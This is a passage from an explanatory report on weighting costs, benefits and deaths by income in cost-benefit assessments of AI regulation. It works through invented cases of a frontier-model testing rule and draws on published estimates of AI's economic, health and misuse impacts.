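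Weighting the costs also resolves two problems with uniform values. The AI safety rule that cost Americans $600 million and saved 110 lives failed at the global average value of $2.7 million per life. That value is the VSL of someone on the world's average income, but the $600 million was in Americans' dollars. With an η and ε of 1, the cost in the same units is about $190 million and the benefit is $297 million, so the rule passes. It also passes with an American reference income, where the benefit is $935 million and the cost is $600 million. The global average and the rich-country value therefore lead to the same verdict once the assessor weights the costs.

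The other problem was that a high uniform value could make poor patients buy safety they don't want. In the example of nurses checking an AI system's decisions, each patient paid $20 for protection that counted as $85 at the American value. With an η of 1, the $20 counts as $400 if the patient pays it, which is more than the $85 benefit, so the programme fails. If an American company and its customers pay, it still counts as $20 and the programme passes. Patients get the result they would choose in both cases, and all deaths have the same value.

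### What weighting did to the price of carbon

Bressler provides the clearest test of how much these choices matter, because he changed the valuation method and kept the physical damage the same. His model covers 184 countries and projects one extra death before 2300 for every 7,309 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2025. About 83% of these deaths are in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

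| Method | Cost of a tonne emitted in 2025 | Multiple of the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths priced by income, dollars unweighted | $237 | 1 |
| Deaths at the global average, dollars unweighted | $380 | 1.6 |
| Equity weights, with US average income as reference | $3,567 | 15 |
| Prioritarian weights, with the same reference | $11,839 | 50 |

In the first row, one death in Ireland counts as much as 76 in Niger. Using a uniform value for each death raises the cost by 60%, much less than one might expect from the long dispute over unequal values. Most of the later rise comes from giving a poorer person's dollar more weight.

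Bressler concludes that valuing lives and livelihoods is now the most consequential choice in the calculation. Switching from the economist William Nordhaus's high discount rate to Nicholas Stern's low one only quadrupled the cost. But comparing the $3,567 with the first two rows exaggerates the difference, because the $3,567 is in the dollars of an average American, while the first two rows use no reference income. American income is roughly three times the world average. With the world average as the reference, the $3,567 would shrink to about $1,100 if η is 1, or about $700 if η is 1.4, which is three to five times the unweighted $237.

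Both factors are correct, but which one applies depends on who would pay to cut emissions. Equity weights justify spending 15 times as much per tonne if average Americans would pay, and three to five times as much if people on the world's average income would.

Prest and colleagues found a smaller effect with a different model. Using the American η of 1.4, with the US median income as the reference, raised the social cost of carbon nearly eightfold. An η of 1 raised it about fourfold, and an η of 2 more than 25 times. About 90% of the world's people earn less than the US median, so almost everyone outside the richest countries gets a weight above one. The model gives each country a single weight, and Prest and colleagues expect that weighting poor and rich people separately within each country would probably raise the figure further.

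They also found that raising η from zero at first lowers the cost of carbon, because later generations will probably be richer and their losses count for less. Above a certain point, the extra weight on poor countries outweighs this effect and the cost rises again. If AI makes everyone richer, a higher η likewise gives more weight to poor countries today and less to later harm.

Few researchers publish weighted figures. Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters (2026), in *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy*, used a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. Almost 40% of those published between 2000 and 2005 used equity weights, compared with fewer than 5% of those from 2020 to 2025. Over the same period the German agency kept recommending weights and the American government briefly allowed them.

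The low share is not good evidence that economists have rejected the idea behind the weights. Zito Guerriero and colleagues find the inconsistency that Stanton criticised, in which economists accept diminishing marginal utility when they discount the future but rarely apply it between rich and poor people. Citing Bressler, they also say that equity weights raise the cost of carbon by a factor of 50, but he got that figure with prioritarian weights, and ordinary equity weights raised the cost by a factor of 15.

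### Four objections

Viscusi, who reviewed the draft circular, argues that its weights reflected the values of the budget office under President Biden rather than those of American society. He points out that Biden promised not to raise income taxes on households earning less than $400,000, while the circular would have counted a dollar to a household at that level as less than ten cents. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis joined a letter opposing the weights. Viscusi wants agencies to report who gains and who loses, and to leave any preference for one group to politicians.

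Leaving the weights out doesn't avoid the problem, because an unweighted sum implicitly uses Negishi weights, which also reflect somebody's values. Biden's promise is weak evidence too, since voters can believe that a dollar matters little to a rich household and still think the household is entitled to keep it. Viscusi also suggests inferring society's weights from past government decisions. Whatever its merits at home, this method would work badly across borders, because foreigners have no vote and the weights inferred for them would mostly reflect their lack of influence.

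His complaint about the evidence for η is stronger. The budget office considered six kinds of evidence and settled on 1.4, but it did not explain how it had combined them, so nobody can repeat the calculation. One review it consulted had put η at 1.6. The size of the total is therefore very uncertain when incomes are far apart. The sign often isn't, and an assessor can check this by calculating the η at which the result changes:

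break-even η = ln(gains ÷ losses) ÷ ln(winners' income ÷ losers' income)

The AI translation system described earlier brought $500 million to Americans and cost translators who earn a twentieth as much $200 million. The break-even η is 0.31, so the policy fails at any value in the usual range. A second rule costs Americans $8 million and saves people who earn a twentieth as much $200,000. Its break-even η is 1.23, so it fails at an η of 1 and passes at 1.4. The assessor should report that the evidence does not settle whether this rule passes.

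Viscusi also shares Robbins's doubt about comparing different people's wellbeing. Choices about risk show how much less a person values a dollar when they are richer, but neither these nor choices about saving can show whether one person gets more out of every dollar than another. Still, it is more reasonable to assume that people are alike in this respect than to assume that richer people get enough extra out of each dollar to cancel the effect of having more of them. An unweighted sum measures welfare only if the second assumption is true.

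Critics also see equity weights as a costly and hidden way to redistribute money. In Viscusi's example, a household earning $25,000 a year owns a house worth $25,000, which counts as $116,400 after weighting. The government could then spend up to $116,400 to protect the house from a flood. If it let the house flood and gave the owner $70,700 instead, the owner and the taxpayers would each be $45,700 better off.

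Like other comparisons with cash, this one counts against a rule only if the government would actually pay the cash. The word "redistribution" also fits some rules better than others. If a safeguard stops criminals from using an American model to rob Kenyan villagers, the villagers keep money that was already theirs. But the company's customers may pay more than the villagers would have lost, and the assessment should show that. The British requirement to print the unweighted result next to the weighted one answers the complaint that the transfer is hidden.

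The last objection is that the weight grows without limit as income approaches zero, so a small group of extremely poor people could determine the result of a worldwide assessment. An income of $60,000 a year is 120 times an income of $500. At an η of 1.4, a dollar lost by the poorer person therefore counts about 814 times as much as a dollar lost by the richer one, and at an η of 2 it counts 14,400 times as much.

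A large weight is not absurd in itself when incomes differ this much. One way to judge it is to convert both losses into shares of income. At an η of 1.4, losing 0.2% of an income of $500 is as bad as losing about 1.4% of an income of $60,000. Many people would accept that, but at an η of 2 the equivalent loss on the higher income is 24%, which is much harder to believe.

Income surveys can miss food that families grow for themselves, which makes the poorest people look poorer than they are and their weights too high. Assessors can reduce this error by measuring consumption instead, including home-grown food. The formula is also accurate only for small changes in income. If an AI farming tool raises someone's income from $500 to $1,000, each extra dollar benefits them less than the last. With an η of 1, applying their starting weight to the whole $500 overstates the benefit by 44%. For large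 losses, the starting weight understates the harm. Assessors can avoid this problem by calculating each person's wellbeing before and after the change, then converting the difference into dollars.

### Prioritarian weights

Equity weights adjust only for what a dollar does for a person's wellbeing. Prioritarians add a second part to the weight, which gives priority to the worse off:

weight = (reference income ÷ own income)^η × (reference wellbeing ÷ own wellbeing)^γ

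This is one common version, in which the new number, γ, sets how much priority the worse off receive. When γ is zero, the formula gives ordinary equity weights. Bressler's prioritarian figure of $11,839 per tonne is 3.3 times his equity-weighted figure. He knows of no government that uses prioritarian weights in cost-benefit analysis.

Prioritarians have to make two assumptions that equity weights don't require. They have to choose γ, an ethical judgement that can't be inferred from studies of spending or saving. They also have to measure levels of wellbeing, not only changes, because the formula divides one person's wellbeing by another's. This requires a zero point, the income at which wellbeing is zero. The table gives the weight of someone on $3,000 relative to someone on $60,000, with an η of 1 and wellbeing equal to the logarithm of the ratio of income to the zero-point income.

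| Income at which wellbeing is zero | γ = 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 20 | 53 | 143 |
| $1,000 | 20 | 75 | 278 |
| $2,000 | 20 | 168 | 1,407 |

Raising the zero point from $500 to $2,000 triples the weight when γ is 1 and multiplies it by ten when γ is 2. The formula doesn't work for anyone below the zero point, so a prioritarian who wants to include the world's poorest people has to set that point extremely low.

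Readers cannot tell from a weight alone whether it includes priority for the worse off. The weight of 53 in the first row equals an ordinary equity weight with an η of 1.33, close to the British value. Someone who privately favours the worse off could therefore choose a high η and present it as a finding about how much money benefits people. Publishing η and γ separately makes this harder.

Prioritarian weights also make a poorer person's death count for more than a richer person's, even when η and ε are equal. The factor is 2.7 in the case that gives a weight of 53. A prioritarian can defend this by arguing that the poorer person has had a worse life and loses what remained of it. But income is a crude measure of how well a life has gone. A formula based on income alone gives more weight to the death of a poor person at 80 than to the death of a rich person at 20, who has had far less of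 life.

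## An assessment worked through under each scheme

The two cases below are invented. A rich country requires AI developers to test frontier models for longer before releasing them. To simplify the arithmetic, this country represents the whole rich world and has a billion people, and four billion others live in a single poor region. Everyone in a region has the same income, and all the effects fall within one year.

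| | Rich region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1 billion | 4 billion |
| Income per person | $60,000 | $3,000 |
| Value of a statistical life (VSL) | $9 million | $0.45 million |
| Cost of the rule | $40 billion | None |
| Deaths in case A | 6,000 prevented | 20,000 caused |
| Deaths in case B | 1,000 prevented | 20,000 prevented |

The poor region's VSL is a twentieth of the rich region's because its incomes are a twentieth as high and the income elasticity of VSL (ε) is 1.

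In case A, longer testing mostly protects people in the rich region, but it also delays medical AI that clinics in the poor region would have used. In case B, misused models would have killed far more people in the poor region, where defences are weaker, and the clinics lose nothing because the models they already have are good enough.

### Case A: safety at home, delay abroad

All amounts are in billions of dollars. The weighted rows use the rich region's income as the reference income, so that region's gains and losses have a weight of one.

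| Scheme | Deaths prevented, rich region | Cost | Deaths caused, poor region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic only | 6,000 × $9m = +54 | −40 | Not counted | **+14** |
| Everyone, unweighted | +54 | −40 | 20,000 × $0.45m = −9 | **+5** |
| Uniform VSL of $2.16m | 6,000 × $2.16m = +13 | −40 | 20,000 × $2.16m = −43 | **−70** |
| Equity weights, η = 1 | +54 | −40 | −9 × 20 = −180 | **−166** |
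| Equity weights, η = 1.4 | +54 | −40 | −9 × 66.3 = −597 | **−583** |
| Prioritarian weights, η = 1 and γ = 1 | +54 | −40 | −9 × 53.4 = −481 | **−467** |

The uniform value is the average VSL of everyone in the two regions:

(1 billion × $9 million + 4 billion × $0.45 million) ÷ 5 billion = $2.16 million

The prioritarian row sets wellbeing to zero at an income of $500, as in one of the earlier examples.

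When people abroad are given standing, the rule still passes, by $5 billion instead of $14 billion, although it causes 14,000 more deaths than it prevents. It fails only when the assessor also raises the value of a death in the poor region or gives a poorer person's dollar more weight.

The result at an η of 1 is easier to follow per person. Each person in the rich region gains $14, or 0.023% of their income. Each person in the poor region faces an extra risk that they would pay $2.25, or 0.075% of their income, to avoid. As a share of income, the loss is about three times the gain, and it falls on four times as many people.

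The uniform value gives a negative total partly because the cost is unweighted, as in the earlier example of a rule that saved 110 lives. At $2.16 million each, the 6,000 deaths prevented in the rich region are worth only $13 billion, so the $40 billion cost would exceed the benefit by $27 billion even if nobody abroad died. In the dollars of someone on the average income of $14,400, the cost counts as $9.6 billion at an η of 1, and the total is −$40 billion. This is the same result as the −$166 billion in the table, expressed in different dollars.

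Case A passes the potential compensation test, since the rich region gains $14 billion and the poor region loses $9 billion. If the rich region paid the $9 billion, nobody would lose by their own valuation. It could instead spend the money on clinics, which would prevent more than 20,000 deaths if each cost less than $450,000 to prevent. Exempting medical systems from the longer tests may be cheaper. If that removed the harm abroad without weakening the protection at home, every scheme in the table would give +$14 billion except the uniform value, which would give −$27 billion.

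### Case B: most of the protection goes abroad

The cost, incomes and prices are the same as before.

| Scheme | Deaths prevented, rich region | Cost | Deaths prevented, poor region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic only | 1,000 × $9m = +9 | −40 | Not counted | **−31** |
| Everyone, unweighted | +9 | −40 | 20,000 × $0.45m = +9 | **−22** |
| Uniform VSL of $2.16m | 1,000 × $2.16m = +2 | −40 | 20,000 × $2.16m = +43 | **+5** |
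| Equity weights, η = 1 | +9 | −40 | +9 × 20 = +180 | **+149** |
| Equity weights, η = 1.4 | +9 | −40 | +9 × 66.3 = +597 | **+566** |
| Prioritarian weights, η = 1 and γ = 1 | +9 | −40 | +9 × 53.4 = +481 | **+450** |

Every verdict in case B is the opposite of the one in case A. With equity weights, the rule that narrowly passed in case A clearly fails, and the rule that failed in case B clearly passes. Weighting moves the result towards whatever is better for the poor region. That may be a stricter rule or an earlier release, so weighting favours neither regulation nor its absence.

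In case B, the rule passes under both the uniform value and the equity weights, but only narrowly under the uniform value. If all deaths count equally and the rich region pays, the rule has to prevent about 18,500 deaths to pass at $2.16 million each, and about 4,400 at $9 million each. A rule that prevented 10,000 deaths would fail at the lower value and pass at the higher one. The difference again comes from leaving the cost unweighted.

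Whether the rule passes in case B also depends on who pays. If developers pass some of the cost on to customers in the poor region, each dollar those customers pay counts as $20 at an η of 1. The rule fails once the poor region pays more than about a fifth of the $40 billion, or roughly $2 per person. An assessor who knows only the total cost can't tell whether the rule passes.

### The numbers at which the answer changes

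In case A, the rich region gains $14 billion and the poor region loses $9 billion. The weighted total is zero when:

14 = 9 × 20^η, so η = ln(14 ÷ 9) ÷ ln(20) ≈ 0.15

In case B, the rich region loses $31 billion and the poor region gains $9 billion, which gives a break-even η of about 0.41. Both break-even values are far below the usual range of 1 to 2, so an assessor who accepts equity weights doesn't need to settle on an exact η.

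These figures assume that ε is 1. Changing ε changes the value of a death in the poor region, and the break-even η moves by the same amount as ε.

| ε | Value of a death in the poor region | Case A fails if η is above | Case B passes if η is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.01 million | Fails even without weights | Passes even without weights |
| 1 | $0.45 million | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| 1.5 | $0.10 million | 0.65 | 0.91 |

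For any η between 1 and 2, the rule fails in case A and passes in case B at all three values of ε. The narrowest margin is in case B, where the rule passes by about $9 billion when η is 1 and ε is 1.5.

The number of deaths matters more. The next table keeps the rich region's figures fixed and shows how many deaths in the poor region would change each verdict.

| Scheme | Case A fails if the rule causes more than | Case B passes if the rule prevents more than |
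|---|---|---|
| Everyone, unweighted | 31,100 deaths | 68,900 deaths |
| Uniform VSL of $2.16m | Fails even with no deaths | 17,500 deaths |
| Equity weights, η = 1 | 1,560 deaths | 3,440 deaths |
| Equity weights, η = 1.4 | 470 deaths | 1,040 deaths |

An assessor who uses equity weights in case A needs to know whether the delay would kill more than about 1,500 people among four billion.

### Weighting the same deaths twice

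Suppose an assessor in case A gives every death the uniform value of $2.16 million and then applies the equity weight of 20 to the poor region:

1. The 6,000 deaths prevented in the rich region are worth $13 billion.
2. The rule costs $40 billion, so the rich region has a net loss of $27 billion.
3. The 20,000 deaths in the poor region are worth $43.2 billion before weighting and $864 billion after it.
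4. The total is −$891 billion, more than five times the correct −$166 billion.

Each death in the poor region now counts as $43.2 million and each death in the rich region as $2.16 million. The assessor meant to treat lives equally but has valued a life in the poor region at twenty times a life in the rich one. With an η of 1.4, the same mistake gives a total of about −$2.9 trillion.

In case A, the mistake doesn't change the sign of the total, so a reader who looks only at the verdict will miss it. But if the delay caused 1,000 deaths in the poor region instead of 20,000, the mistake would change the total at an η of 1 from +$5 billion to −$70 billion.

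### Real estimates of what AI does for incomes

An assessor of a real rule would need estimates for each line of these tables. The most developed estimates are for output. In *The Global Impact of AI*, written for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) modelled how generative AI would change GDP over ten years. They assumed a rise in productivity and scaled it for each group of countries by the share of jobs that AI can affect, the countries' preparedness, and their access to the technology.

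| Group | GDP gain after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, plus Russia | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

In the high case, someone on $60,000 in the United States would gain $3,240 a year and someone on $3,000 in a low-income country would gain $81. The first gain is 40 times as large in dollars but only twice as large as a share of income. If η is above about 1.23, the $81 adds more to welfare than the $3,240. People who agree that AI widens the income gap between countries can therefore still disagree about which person it helps more.

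The same figures give a rough cost of delay. If output rises in a straight line over the ten years, delaying all of AI's gains by six and a half weeks would cost the rich region about $40 billion a year, the same as the rule costs in the two cases. It would also cost the poor region about $4 billion a year, which the cases leave out. At an η of 1, that $4 billion counts as about $80 billion. Case B would still pass, but with less than half its original margin. This estimate of the cost of delay is probably too high for a testing rule, because people would keep using the models already on sale.

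Restricting access for longer would cost poor countries much more. Cerutti and colleagues also modelled a decade in which emerging and low-income countries other than China get only half the productivity gains, because export controls and shortages limit their access. This lowered those countries' GDP gains by about one percentage point on average. In the example's poor region, 1% of income is $120 billion a year.

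The weakest part of the model is the assumed rise in productivity. Cerutti and colleagues chose 1.5% and 4.3% for the United States over ten years, while estimates by the other economists they cite range from 0.7% to 12.4%. Cerutti and colleagues also leave out health, deaths and inequality within countries.

Other studies support the ranking of countries. *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), an OECD paper, predicts that poorer countries will gain less because they have fewer of the knowledge-intensive services where most of the gains occur. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, from the Bank for International Settlements, finds the same pattern in the short run.

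The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a more hopeful outlook for poor countries, estimating that even in the worst case, AI would raise their potential growth above the low average of the early 2020s. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) reports that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2% in high-income countries. It could make another 16.2% of jobs more productive in the first group and 18.7% in the second. The foreword to the report puts the shares exposed to automation much higher, at less than a tenth and more than a third, though the ratio between the two groups is similar. These are shares of jobs, so an assessor would still have to estimate how much income people lose and how soon they find other work.

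The number of people a delay affects depends on how many would use the new models. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that two in three people already use AI in some high-income countries, but close to 5% do in many low-income ones. At 5%, the example's poor region would have 200 million users. Case A would then mean one death for every 10,000 users, which seems high for a delay of a few months. Use is spreading quickly, though, and patients can benefit from a clinic's AI without using any themselves.

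### What trials show about medical AI in poorer countries

Evidence on health is much thinner. The World Bank found that only 0.2% of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. Results from one country also may not carry over to another, as the World Bank's own examples show. In Bangladesh, AI-assisted imaging increased the number of patients screened each day for diabetic eye disease by 40%. A medical AI trained on rich countries' data, however, suggested more lab tests than made sense in Nigeria.

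*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large trials, which took place in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that checked their notes and decisions. Clinical officers are health workers with three years of training who provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients, and an expert panel judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days.

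Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The plausible range ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial didn't establish a benefit. Their central estimate corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. The language model cost four cents per patient, so if that estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in model use.

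These results can't show whether case A's 20,000 deaths are realistic. At five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, a tool used in a billion visits a year would prevent 5 million failures. To reach 20,000, one in 250 of those failures would have to be a death, and the trial had only six deaths, far too few to estimate that share.

The trial also compared using a language model with using none, whereas a testing rule delays the next model while clinics keep the current one. Case A therefore needs the difference in benefit between two models, which is probably smaller. Better models may not help much if clinicians ignore their advice. When reviewers checked 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts, they rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, but the clinical officers had followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases.

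An earlier, larger study of the same tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits but didn't settle whether the tool improves patients' health, because it relied on physicians' ratings of the care. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI. The better ratings are encouraging, but the later trial also found better clinical notes without a clear improvement in patients' health.

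Forecasters have estimated deaths directly, though over a much longer period. A mid-2026 survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, asked experts about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median forecast for 2050 was 1.65 million deaths if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid.

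If that gap of 1.15 million opened evenly from 2026, it would widen by about 48,000 deaths a year. Delaying the whole process by five months would then mean about 20,000 more deaths in each year, the number in case A. But many of the forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much in the near term, and blamed poverty and inadequate health systems for the deaths. A world with rapid AI progress may also differ from a slower one in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure AI's effect.

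The same experts expected rapid progress to raise growth more in advanced economies than in developing ones. Their median forecast for growth in 2050 was 5% a year in advanced economies, up from about 2% over the past two decades, and close to 6% in developing economies, up from 4.4% in 2025.

### Forecasts of deaths from misuse

Researchers who estimate misuse deaths usually report a worldwide total. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated that expected deaths from epidemics started deliberately by individuals would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if AI systems passed certain capability thresholds and nobody took further precautions. Righetti valued the additional 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion, using an American VSL of $8.75 million for all of them.

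An epidemic would kill people in many countries. If the 12,000 deaths fell on the example's two regions in proportion to population, their unweighted value would be $26 billion, because four-fifths of the victims would be in the poor region. The higher figure is close to what equity weights give at an η of 1, so it is suitable for comparing with costs that Americans pay. But Righetti also concludes that harm on this scale would count as severe under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose threshold he gives as $100 billion. Harm valued at $26 billion would fall below that threshold, though the framework also has a separate one based on deaths.

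Suppose the testing rule prevented half of these deaths. It would save 6,000 lives, as many as in case A's rich region, but only 1,200 of them would be in the rich region. Without weighting, the benefit would be $13 billion, less than the $40 billion cost, and the rule would fail. At an η of 1, the benefit would be $54 billion, enough to cover the cost if the rule did no harm abroad.

The uncertainty about deaths is much larger than the effect of the choice of weights. Righetti's estimate of 14,000 deaths has a 90% range of 1,200 to 305,000, a factor of about 250. Switching from unweighted values to equity weights raises the benefit roughly fourfold. Eleven experts and forecasters who reviewed the estimate gave a median of 8,000 deaths, with a proportionally wider range of 550 to 250,000.

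An assessor also needs to know how many deaths a rule would prevent. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most of them expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025.

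In a related scenario, the experts thought safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. That would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year if an epidemic killed 100,000 people, and about 21,000 if it killed 2.5 million, the figure in Righetti's model. The safeguards included a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, so a rule on testing AI models would account for only part of the benefit.

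Surveys that combine deaths with financial losses are harder to use. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. An assessor can't put this event into either case without knowing which threshold it would reach. The survey's cybercrime forecasts are in dollars, with losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. But these are losses reported to the FBI, so they would mostly fill the rich region's column and leave the poor region's blank.

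Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Treated as equivalent, these thresholds imply a value of $100,000 per death, which is less than a quarter of the VSL in the example's poor region and one two-hundredth of the figure implied by the American state laws. Saeri and colleagues warn, however, that the levels for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. They also asked which sectors and groups, such as AI users and developers, were most vulnerable, but the results don't divide the harm between rich and poor countries.

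### When a catastrophe outweighs everything else

The two cases leave out the chance of a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of major risks, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

Ten per cent of the example's population is 500 million people. At an η of 1, case A fails by $166 billion, which is the value of about 18,400 deaths at $9 million each. If longer testing also reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by 1 in 27,000, the total would rise to zero, and any larger reduction would make the rule pass. The experts' two forecasts differ by about 250 times that much, but they compare slow and rapid progress, not outcomes with and without a testing rule. Nobody has measured the effect of longer testing on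 this risk, and a rule that let a less careful rival take the lead could increase it. If an assessor includes the catastrophe, case A's verdict therefore depends mostly on a guess about a very small change in probability, whichever weights they choose.

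## Who should set the weights and how to report them

In both worked cases, the testing rule passed or failed depending on the weights, so it matters who chooses them. Researchers can narrow the choice with evidence, but someone still needs the authority to make it.

### What evidence can settle

Each number that goes into a weight involves some facts and some judgement.

| Number | What researchers can estimate | What someone has to decide |
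|---|---|---|
| Weight on people abroad (λ) | How much of the effect falls abroad | How far a government may favour its own people |
| Income elasticity of VSL (ε) | How much more richer people pay for safety | Whether the value of a death should follow what people pay |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | How much less a dollar helps as income rises | Whether everyone's wellbeing counts equally |
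| Priority for the worse off (γ) | What people say about it in surveys | How much priority to give |

Bressler and Heal distinguish weights based on evidence about diminishing marginal utility from weights that express a society's goals about inequality. They prefer the evidence-based weights, which are a sensible default for an analyst with no other instructions. Using them still requires a large judgement, because studies of saving and risk can support an η of 1.4 but can't show that a Kenyan's wellbeing should count as much as an American's.

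### Analysts, governments and international bodies

Analysts know the evidence best, and they have to use some number when the law and official guidance don't supply one, but they are not elected. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Using Distributional Weights in Circular A-4 Would Encourage Wasteful Rent-Seeking* (2023), a comment on the draft American circular, describes cost-benefit analysis as a check on agencies, which should act as agents and stay within their mandate. The check is weak if an agency can choose the weights for its own rule. For example, an agency free to pick any η between 1 and 1.4 can decide whether a rule with a break-even η of 1.23 passes. Banning equity weights would not solve this, because being able to choose whether to count people abroad gives an agency similar freedom. The conflict of interest is worse when an AI developer assesses its own model.

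A national government answers to voters and can require every agency to use the same weights. But people in other countries can't vote in its elections, and a new administration can drop the weights, as President Trump's did in 2025.

A precedent from another policy area may also settle the weights a government uses for AI. Bressler and Heal found no American regulatory analysis that put a monetary value on deaths in other countries before the carbon estimates did. In 1996 NASA considered the risk that debris from the International Space Station would kill people in the United States and elsewhere, but it didn't put a monetary value on those deaths. The EPA described the foreign health benefits of a mercury rule only in words. Bressler and Heal expect the carbon figure to set a precedent for other global dangers, such as a pandemic that starts with a leak from a high-security laboratory.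 AI misuse is also a global danger, so the same precedent could apply to it.

An international body would give a say to the governments of people who bear the harm. Such a body can stop a method its members find unacceptable, as happened in 1995 when governments rejected the climate panel's unequal values for lives. Agreeing on a replacement is harder. The panel didn't recommend a common value until 2001, and a six-year delay would be far too long for AI.

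Ministers may also represent their poorest citizens badly, and any voting rule adds its own weights. If each country has one vote, a person in a country of a million people has about 1,400 times as much influence as a person in India. If votes depend on financial contributions, richer people count for more, much as they do in an unweighted sum.

Researchers can also ask the public directly. Two studies from 2026 show how far the answers can help.

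### A British survey on unequal wellbeing

In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 UK adults how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point on a scale from 0 to 10. They fixed the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a rating from 0 to 100.

| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
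|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median importance | 100 (fixed) | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |

Nobody could rate a higher step above 100, so the comparison with the fixed step leans towards helping the worse off. Layard and Oparina left that step out when they fitted this formula:

value of one more point = constant × (life satisfaction)^−α

If α is zero, a point counts the same for everyone. At the estimated value of 0.48, a point for someone at 2 counts about twice as much as a point for someone at 8.

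This α plays the same role as γ in prioritarian weights. It is not an estimate of η, because respondents compared points of satisfaction rather than dollars. An assessor who mistook 0.48 for η would count a dollar about 4 times for someone with a twentieth of the reference income, instead of at least 20 times. Using 0.48 for γ in the worked cases, where γ was 1, would lower the prioritarian weight from 53 to about 32. That substitution assumes that wellbeing calculated from income behaves like life satisfaction.

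About 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense at all, and their answers gave an α of −0.10, compared with 0.61 among those who said the questions made complete sense. Layard and Oparina conclude that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality. That is plausible, but people who think every point matters equally would also rate every step the same, and some of them may have found the question senseless for that reason.

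The method affects the result even more. Layard and Oparina compare their survey with a study by Cooper and colleagues, who offered 300 UK adults gambles between levels of life satisfaction. In the gambles, moving someone from 8 to 10 was worth about 2% to 12% as much as moving someone from 2 to 4, compared with more than 50% in the survey. The gambles would correspond to an α of roughly 1.8 to 3.3, so a point for someone at 2 would count between 12 and almost 100 times as much as a point for someone at 8.

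Layard and Oparina call the right degree of priority "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer". Their survey is decent evidence that the British public wants to give the worse off some priority, but a government that adopts 0.48 still has to defend that value as an ethical choice.

### A survey on poverty and death in seven countries

In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2026) surveyed nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the UK and the US to compare years spent in poverty with years of life lost. Respondents imagined having a painless disease that would kill them in D years. A drug would give them N more years, but paying for it would leave them below their country's poverty line for the rest of their lives.

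Let θ be the share of a year's wellbeing that a person loses by spending that year in poverty. If the person gives future years the same value as present ones, the drug is worth taking when:

(D + N) × (1 − θ) > D, or θ < N ÷ (D + N)

Someone with ten years left who refuses ten more years in poverty has a θ of at least 0.5. The researchers varied D and N to find out how θ differs between people.

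| Country | Median θ | Mean θ |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| South Africa | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| India | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| UK | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| US (2025 survey) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Indonesia | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Colombia | 0.97 | 0.80 |

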